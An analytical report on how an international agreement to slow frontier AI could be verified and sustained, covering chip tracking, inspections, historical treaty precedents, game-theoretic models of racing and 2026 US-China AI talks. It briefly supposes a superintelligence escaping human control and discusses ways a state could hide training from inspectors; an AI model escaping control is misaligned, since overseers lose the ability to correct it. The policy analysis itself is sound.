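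Inspectors can improve their chances by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. If a fraction f of the jobs are false and the inspectors rerun n of them, chosen at random, the probability of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one job in a hundred is false, rerunning 300 jobs chosen at random would detect the cheating about 95 per cent of the time. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false job, which nobody can guarantee yet. The inspectors would also need a computer that both countries trusted not to leak the owner's models and data.

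Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical:

- Security features inside the chip could log what it does. They would give the most detailed picture, but only if the chip's owner, who might be a government with excellent engineers, could not tamper with them.
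- Network taps could copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Some versions would fit existing chips.
- Sensors could measure electricity use and other physical signs, and inspectors could combine these with reruns.

The other three methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If each method worked as intended, anyone cheating would have to evade all six. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but many of those solutions have yet to be built or tested.

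Research in 2026 has begun to fill the gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, so that neither side has to trust the other's hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses the electric current flowing into a chip to check whether the chip is doing what its operator says, including cases where training is hidden among declared work for users. The measurements come from a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, so the method is far from ready for a data center with thousands of chips.

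### Whistleblowers and the limits on research

A secret project needs researchers, technicians, builders and suppliers, and any of them might talk. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying them too, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Its programme gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But an engineer who exposes a military project in an authoritarian state risks far more than one who reports fraud at an American bank, and a small, loyal group might never produce a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well whistleblower programmes work.

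Inspectors would depend on such people most when enforcing the limits on research, which leaves few physical traces. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, an amount no known method could reliably detect. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to test its results, but it could make a lot of progress before then.

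Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check compliance, including resident auditors, searches under an international warrant, and AI tools that scan a company's code for forbidden research. Checking is easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, mostly because people would obey the law and investors would leave.

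Even the less optimistic end of that range would slow progress considerably. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a tenth of the effort would stretch the time for a hundredfold fall in the compute needed from about four years to about 42. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because the people who carried on would be among the most determined and AI systems can increasingly do the work. A government can't question a program running on a few chips in a basement or offer it asylum, as it could with a researcher.

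### Which methods are ready

Governments could start sending inspectors, collecting sales records, studying satellite images and protecting whistleblowers almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. For example, an inspector who can walk through a data centre and seal its doors does not need a chip that reports its own location. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes export checks that governments could introduce within about a year.

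The technical methods would take longer to be ready. The draft cites an estimate that chips secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years, though weaker versions could be possible in months. Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on device in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the methods best suited to a treaty are speculative or still need research, and that the methods available now would be of limited use for a treaty.

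An early agreement would therefore have to be intrusive, with foreign inspectors living beside sensitive data centres, or else leave many chips switched off. For a less intrusive agreement, governments would have to fund the missing technology several years beforehand, which is a good argument for the preparation that AI company employees requested in "Pacing the Frontier".

### Training spread over many sites

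An owner could divide a large training run among many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days. This would be illegal because the draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but each site would look harmless on its own. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding data centres.

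Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips regularly have to exchange their corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange is 200 gigabytes. Sending that much data would take about a minute at 25 gigabits a second, the limit in the draft's definition of a cluster, and nearly half an hour at 1 gigabit a second. Using a finished model only requires sending a few kilobytes of text, so a slow connection would hinder training but barely affect ordinary use.

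The method would stop working if researchers learned to train well while exchanging less data, or exchanging it less often, because slow connections would no longer be an obstacle. The draft therefore bans research on decentralised training, but it cannot remove methods already published.

### Gains made after training

A developer can also improve an existing model with further training. The draft limits this to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models, and the 16-chip rule does much less to enforce it. At the speed used above, 16 chips reach 10²³ FLOP in six months. At the faster speed Scher and colleagues assume, they need only ten weeks. Going over the limit would be illegal, but the owner could do it with a cluster small enough to keep at home without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues say the limit on unmonitored chips might have to fall to eight, which would only double the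 time.

Some gains need no training. A model may do better if its user lets it reason for longer, runs many copies or writes a better prompt. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so they don't count towards the thresholds. The Technical Body would test models for unexpected improvements and could propose lower thresholds if it found any, but people could already achieve those improvements by then.

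Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. This mattered less when they wrote the draft in 2025, because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence, but METR has since thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A data centre full of permitted models could be doing forbidden research, even with a slow connection. To detect this, inspectors would have to monitor what the models were writing, which is far more intrusive than counting chips and would expose users' private business.

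### Released open-weight models

When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download and keep them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the developer can't recall or repair an open-weight model, and that users can remove or forge the data showing where it came from. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many were freely available. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using them. The draft aims only to prevent large modifications through its limit of 10²³ FLOP, which a small private cluster can reach in months.

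An agreement could stop companies from publishing the weights of more capable models. It would work best if it came into force before anyone had released a model that was already dangerous, because inspectors could not collect all the copies afterwards. Each more capable open-weight model released before then raises the level of capability that would remain available despite the agreement.

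## Nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and smallpox as precedents

Team Human's organisers argue that governments could agree to slow frontier AI development because countries have solved global problems together before. They cite the treaty that limited nuclear weapons, the agreement that saved the ozone layer and the eradication of smallpox.

A single successful precedent is enough to show that rival governments sometimes accept costly limits and keep to them. The further conclusion, by analogy, that they could do the same for frontier AI follows only if AI resembles the earlier cases in whatever made cooperation work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes only the first, more modest claim. It says that earlier treaties show similar mechanisms are feasible but don't guarantee that they would work for AI.

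A simple inequality helps to compare the cases. Let G be what a country gains by breaking an agreement, P the chance that others catch it, F what it loses if they do, and H the harm that cheating does to the cheater itself, caught or not. Cheating pays if:

G > P × F + H

Nobody can put exact numbers on these terms, but they differ a great deal from one case to another.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

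Governments signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and it came into force in 1970. The text, in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China.

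These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The other members promise not to acquire them, and to let the IAEA inspect all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to nuclear energy, with a promise of technical help, and every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming.

When diplomats proposed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, some people predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within 20 years. Today there are nine, and 191 countries have joined the treaty. The treaty isn't the only reason, since allies such as Japan and West Germany could also rely on American nuclear protection. But it made going without a bomb more sensible for many governments. A country that built one would probably push its neighbours into building their own, so it made sense not to, as long as inspectors could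 confirm that the neighbours weren't building one either.

The treaty did not stop the countries that already had nuclear weapons from building more. The world's stockpile grew from just under 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, and fell later because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made separate deals. Disarmament is still the weaker part of the treaty. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that successive drafts at the treaty's May 2026 review conference lost or softened passages on the urgency of disarmament and on the expansion of arsenals.

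The analogy with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a serious problem. Team Human wants the leading AI powers to restrain themselves, but an AI treaty copied from the NPT would let the United States and China go on building frontier models while stopping everyone else from starting.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, compares the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. They think a similar basis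 for an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

### What inspectors found and missed

The organisers write that the IAEA "verifies nuclear compliance worldwide", but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and they open only some of their facilities to inspectors.

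In routine inspections, a government declares its nuclear material and inspectors check that none has gone missing. This works well for declared material but can miss undeclared material, so Iraq could accept inspections and still run a secret programme. The world learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council forced it to accept inspections anywhere, at any time. Even then, the IAEA reported, Iraqis removed material from a site after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved. The inspectors had photographs, and concluded that Iraq had been enriching uranium by using magnets to sort its atoms by weight.

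Kelley (2023) took part in these inspections and describes them in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. One of his examples is a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that was secretly producing refined uranium ore. The IAEA did not know about the plant, but the United States did, and bombed it on the third night of its air campaign. An AI watchdog would probably depend just as heavily on what national intelligence agencies chose to tell it.

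After Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more power to ask questions and visit suspicious sites. Signing it is voluntary. The IAEA already had the right to demand "special inspections", but Kelley argues that it has in effect forfeited that right by not using it for about 50 years, apart from minor exceptions in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Such a demand can set off a diplomatic crisis, so the agency prefers informal visits that both sides can call voluntary. The IAEA's record suggests that even one challenge inspection under the draft AI agreement would be hard to order.

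Inspection is far easier when a country wants to prove it is honest. South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons in the 1980s, then dismantled them. In 1993 it announced what it had done and invited the IAEA to inspect. Checking the weapons work took about 30 person-days in the field, and the main facts were clear within six months. But the IAEA took until 2010 to formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or properly accounted for.

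Even correct findings may not settle a dispute. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq even though it was cooperating by early 2003 and the IAEA had thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme remained there.

Kelley also describes an attempt to let inspectors check something secret without learning the secret, a problem AI inspectors would face too. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers, machines that would measure material from a warhead and help inspectors reach a decision without showing them classified details. Russia and the United States might have tolerated some leakage to each other, but officials judged the risk of exposing weapon designs to inspectors from other countries too high. The partners declared the programme a success in 2002 but never used it. AI inspectors would need an equivalent that governments trusted more.

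### North Korea's exit and the treaty's present troubles

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, notes reports that the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. The treaty gave North Korea 18 months to bring an inspection agreement into force. North Korea took more than six years, until April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Inspectors then found discrepancies in its declarations. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

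In this case, detection was likely, but the government was willing to accept the penalty, even when that meant sanctions and isolation. The treaty also made leaving easy, because a member need only give three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The draft AI agreement sensibly requires 12 months' notice and the removal of chips beforehand, though a government determined to leave might also refuse to hand over its chips.

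The May 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States had insisted on a passage faulting Iran. Iran objected to that passage and to the removal of an earlier one condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The treaty's legal obligations still stand. But a government asked to register its data centres might reasonably worry that the register would be used to choose targets, particularly under a draft that permits military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

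### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while researchers were still establishing that CFCs had caused the hole.

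Every country that emitted CFCs contributed to the damage to the ozone layer, so none could fix it alone. Scientific American's *The World Solved Acid Rain. We Can Also Solve Climate Change* points out that a country taking the lead would have adopted unpopular policies without making much difference to the global problem. Some countries still acted early, including the United States, which banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

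The negotiators made joining attractive. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid to convert their factories. Chemical companies could also develop substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stood to profit from selling them. In terms of the inequality, G was small because a country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators.

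The first version of the protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Poorer ones had until 2010. By a two-thirds vote, members can tighten the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers, and the change binds even those that voted against it. An amendment to the NPT, by contrast, needs a majority that includes all the nuclear-weapon states, and it binds only the countries that ratify it.

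Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99 per cent. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed to phase those down too.

Governments report their own figures under the Montreal Protocol, and no inspectorate visits chemical plants, but scientists can check the figures by measuring the air. In 2018 atmospheric chemists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped. A secret AI training run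 would be much harder to detect, because it releases nothing into the atmosphere that a foreign laboratory could identify.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, available alternatives and help for countries that would otherwise lose out. AI lacks the consensus, since experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Alternatives to more capable models exist for some purposes. A hospital that wants help reading scans can use existing models, and specialised tools could keep improving during a slowdown. But a company or government that wants the best model has no alternative to a more capable one.

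### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it worldwide. The WHO adopted the plan the following year, but progress was slow until it began a better-funded campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

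The Cold War rivals cooperated unusually well against smallpox. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the eradication campaign for most of its duration. The biology also helped, because no animal carries the virus, the vaccine gives long protection, and the rash is so distinctive that health workers could find outbreaks by showing villagers a photograph.

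Smallpox eradication is the weakest of the three parallels, because no country gained anything by keeping the disease. A government that skipped vaccination did serious harm to its own people first. Rich countries also benefited from eradication, since they had to keep vaccinating their own citizens until the virus was gone everywhere. The difficulty was reaching everyone in poor or war-torn places, which took money, vaccine and skilled staff. To slow frontier AI, governments would have to get the richest and most capable competitors to hold back from something they badly want.

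Smallpox eradication is still useful evidence that hostile powers can work together on a technical task that benefits both. That is encouraging for joint safety research, or for sharing warnings about dangerous incidents. But the only reason a government might have wanted smallpox was to use it as a weapon.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

A critic would choose the Biological Weapons Convention as the precedent, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Negotiators finished quickly, partly because the United States had given up such weapons in 1969 and partly because the treaty left out inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

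In April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network that became the core of the largest known biological weapons programme. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and developed antibiotic-resistant germs. The Soviet Union had proposed eradicating smallpox, but Kanatjan Alibekov, one of Biopreparat's senior scientists, later described the country's production of the virus for weapons.

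In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and without inspections nobody could prove otherwise. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, 15 years after it began. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed Pasechnik's account in 1992.

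The inequality fits this case well. The Soviet leadership saw military value in the weapons, had little reason to expect to be caught, and gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty. In 1991 members set up a committee to study how to check compliance, and they later began negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. The convention now has 189 members and still has no inspectorate.

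Another AI campaign, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, lists this convention beside the NPT as proof that cooperation is possible despite mutual distrust. The convention shows that rivals can agree on a text, but it is also a warning that they may not keep to it.

Team Human promises to track AI chips as countries track the ingredients for nuclear and biological weapons, but countries track the biological ingredients less closely. Some governments license laboratories that handle dangerous germs, but no international body keeps a register of germs as the IAEA does of nuclear material. Such a register would be difficult to keep because a scientist can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. Chips, like uranium, can't be multiplied this way, but anyone who has the file of a trained model can copy it endlessly.

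Inspectors can check compliance with a ban on weapons made from dual-use materials. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention created an organisation that inspects factories and has verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the two strongest precedents for an enforceable AI agreement.

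### Which features carry over to frontier AI

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules would apply best to AI. The draft AI agreement already forbids selling chips to non-members, and exclusion would hurt more than it did with CFCs because so few companies make advanced chips. Countries without frontier AI companies would also want something in return for joining, as countries did under the NPT and the Montreal Protocol. They could be offered access to existing models, or to computing power for medicine and science.

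The Montreal Protocol's method of tightening limits by majority vote would be particularly useful, since better algorithms weaken any fixed compute threshold. But it would be difficult to negotiate, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries vote on how much computing power it may use.

The time these agreements took is a much worse fit.

| Case | First step | Agreement or programme begins | Later outcome |
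|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Bombs used in 1945 | NPT in force in 1970 | Nine nuclear-armed states in 2026 |
| Ozone layer | Scientific warning in 1974 | Protocol in force in 1989 | CFC phase-out date for poorer countries in 2010 |
| Smallpox | Soviet proposal in 1958 | WHO programme in 1959 | Eradication declared in 1980 |
| Biological weapons | American renunciation in 1969 | Convention in force in 1975 | Soviet violation exposed from 1989 |

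Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer and the signing of the Montreal Protocol. The length of the tasks AI agents can complete grew from seconds to hours in about four years. A shock can speed up diplomacy. Hatz cites work by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the atomic bomb led governments to consider plans for international control that would normally have seemed naive. Those plans failed, and the successful treaty came two decades later and required much less of the great powers.

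H is the hardest term to judge for AI. A government that expects a superintelligence to obey whoever builds it will see cheating much as the Soviet Union saw biological weapons, as a secret advantage over its rivals. A government that expects the system to escape control will see cheating as closer to starting a smallpox outbreak at home, so it has a reason to hold back even when nobody is watching. The campaign's analogy therefore depends heavily on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing come to share its view of the danger. Evidence that convinced them could do as much to sustain an agreement as better inspections.

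The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent for two rivals limiting themselves than any of the campaign's three. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Its negotiators had an easier job than AI negotiators would, because the missiles were large, had no civilian use and belonged entirely to governments. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

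## The objection from competition

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would change who builds the most powerful AI without stopping anyone from building it. If careful developers slow down, they say, less careful ones would overtake them and build the first superintelligence with fewer precautions, making the world less safe.

Even a short lead might matter a lot. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, points out that if automated research sped up progress tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. If one country started automated research seven months before its rival, it would have made almost six years of progress at the old pace by the time the rival started. The advantage might last for years or permanently, which gives both countries a reason to take risks to be first.

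The objection holds only if a rival is close behind, would not also slow down, and is less careful than the developer it would overtake. These conditions apply differently to companies and states.

### Rivalry between companies

A company that slows down alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to one that doesn't. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the laboratories therefore want government-backed guidance that holds every company to the same rules at the same time and includes a way to verify that a slowdown is happening.

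One government can solve this problem by law. If Congress made every developer wait 90 days before using a new model for research, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would gain on the other. The US government has already shown that it can hold back particular models. According to Nolan, in the two months before the employees' letter of July 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures restricted who could use finished models, but a slowdown would need similar powers over training.

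American law can reach foreign companies that want to do business in the United States, but it cannot bind a laboratory in Hangzhou that has no interest in doing so. No international court or police force can make the United States and China keep an agreement, so one between them lasts only while both prefer to keep it.

### A game with two countries

A simple way to examine this is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

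| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to slow down, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing, so it races. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing, so it still races. B faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 1 each. If both had slowed, each would have gotten 3.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used in July to describe the position of both laboratories and countries. Promises don't solve it, because each country does better by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

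### If the racer also bears the danger

Racing alone is worth 4 only if the winner can control what it builds. Suppose the risk of losing control lowers that payoff to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. If A expects B to slow down, A now slows down too, because it gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing. If A expects B to race, it still races, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing.

There are now two stable outcomes: both countries slow down, or both race. Which one they reach depends on trust. If A thinks that B will slow down with probability p, its expected payoffs are:

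slowing: 3p

racing: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Slowing down is the better choice when p is greater than 1/2, so each country has to think the other will probably slow down too. Neither gains by racing ahead when the other has slowed down, so neither needs inspections to stop it from cheating. But each needs some reason to believe that the other also sees the danger.

How dangerous AI has to be for this to happen depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a disaster counts as −6, and a country that races alone suffers one with probability d and otherwise gets 4. Racing alone is then worth:

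4 × (1 − d) − 6 × d = 4 − 10d

This falls to 3 when the risk is 10 per cent and to 2 when it is 20 per cent. On these invented numbers, a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent still faces the prisoner's dilemma. One that puts it at 15 per cent would slow down only if it were at least two-thirds sure that the other government would too.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that governments would accept much larger risks. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and think officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. By contrast, before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who dread defeat that much would give being left behind a value far below 0. If they put it at −10, with racing alone still worth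 2, they would have to be about 92 per cent sure that the other country would slow down before doing so themselves.

### If inspectors can catch a cheat

Inspections matter most when cheating is tempting, so let racing alone pay 4 again. Both countries agree to slow down, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability q. Once they do, the agreement collapses, both countries race, and each gets 1. A cheat can therefore expect:

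4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q

Keeping the agreement yields a payoff of 3. Restraint holds when 3 is greater than 4 − 3q, or when q is greater than 1/3.

That is a fairly modest requirement. If each independent check had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a cheat, four would be enough, because together they would expose it about 34 per cent of the time. False alarms raise the requirement. If there is a 10 per cent chance that inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country and wreck the agreement, the expected payoff from honesty falls to 2.8 and q has to exceed 40 per cent.

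The size of the payoff from racing alone matters more. If it is W instead of 4, q has to exceed (W − 3) ÷ (W − 1).

| Payoff from racing alone | Chance of being caught needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 4 | 33% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 98% |

A government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent control of the world is near the bottom of the table, and no inspection system could satisfy it, while one that expects a useful economic advantage is near the top. Claims that AI will be decisive can therefore undermine an agreement, even when the people making them want one.

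### What the game leaves out

Cooperation is easier than the game suggests because real governments can choose again every year. Each can slow down a little, see whether the other follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. But the calculation also assumes that inspectors catch cheating in time. If they found a secret project only after it had succeeded, q would effectively be zero.

The game also treats each country as one person with one set of aims. A president, a legislature, an army and a group of AI companies may value the four outcomes differently, and a newly elected government may not keep its predecessor's promises. Nobody knows the true payoffs either. Two officials can agree on the reasoning and still disagree about whether to race because one thinks loss of control is likely and the other doesn't.

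A country that falls behind would still suffer if its rival built a superintelligence and lost control of it. This shared risk makes a joint slowdown more valuable, but it doesn't give either country a reason to slow down alone if the other is going to race anyway.

### The size of the American lead

The game starts with equal players, but the United States is ahead. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In July, Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap.

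A country with a lead this small can't slow down much on its own without losing it, but an agreement's effect on the lead depends on the kind of limit it sets. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that capability rises by 12 points a year in both countries. A seven-month lead is then 7 points.

| Policy | What happens to the 7-point lead |
|---|---|
| Only the United States stops | Gone after 7 months |
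| Only the United States halves its pace | Gone after 14 months |
| Both stop at the current American level | Gone after 7 months |
| Both halve their pace | Still 7 points, and now worth 14 months |

A shared speed limit would thus preserve the American lead and double it when measured in time, while a shared ceiling would let China catch up. American negotiators should therefore prefer the speed limit, and Chinese negotiators the ceiling. An agreement might have to combine the two or offer China something else, such as access to chips.

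The unilateral rows probably exaggerate how fast the lead would disappear, because trailing developers learn from leading ones. One way they do this is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream* notes that American developers have detected Chinese companies attempting this. If new American models arrived more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy, though nobody has reliably measured how much that would slow them.

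The American government tries to protect the lead with export controls on chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced that China can buy, and that buyers need a licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power.

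Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If he is right, Chinese chips are much further behind than Chinese models, which suggests that Chinese developers make up for weak domestic hardware in other ways, such as foreign chips, more efficient methods or distillation. According to Asia Times, the consensus in China is that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

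Export controls reduce what China can gain by racing now. They also give China a reason to build a chip supply that foreigners cannot cut off, and it may suspect that an American proposal to slow down is another attempt to hold it back.

### What China has said and proposed

China's leaders speak more favourably of international AI rules than President Trump does. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, to be based in Shanghai. A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Asia Times reports that at the conference China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world.

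In November 2026 Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). That wording is close to Team Human's, but Xi did not suggest limiting the pace of development or training compute. At home, the Chinese government wants faster adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027.

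People who doubt China's sincerity can point out that general rules constrain it little and that the country in second place naturally favours restraints on the leader. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show that China would refuse a mutual slowdown. Neither government has publicly offered the other one, so whether China would agree is untested.

### What the talks of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time.

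After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump said the two leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They were the first under Trump, though Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

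During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

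After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. This goes further than a statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese report of the meeting mentions human control only in general terms, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

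Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments promised another round of the dialogue by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

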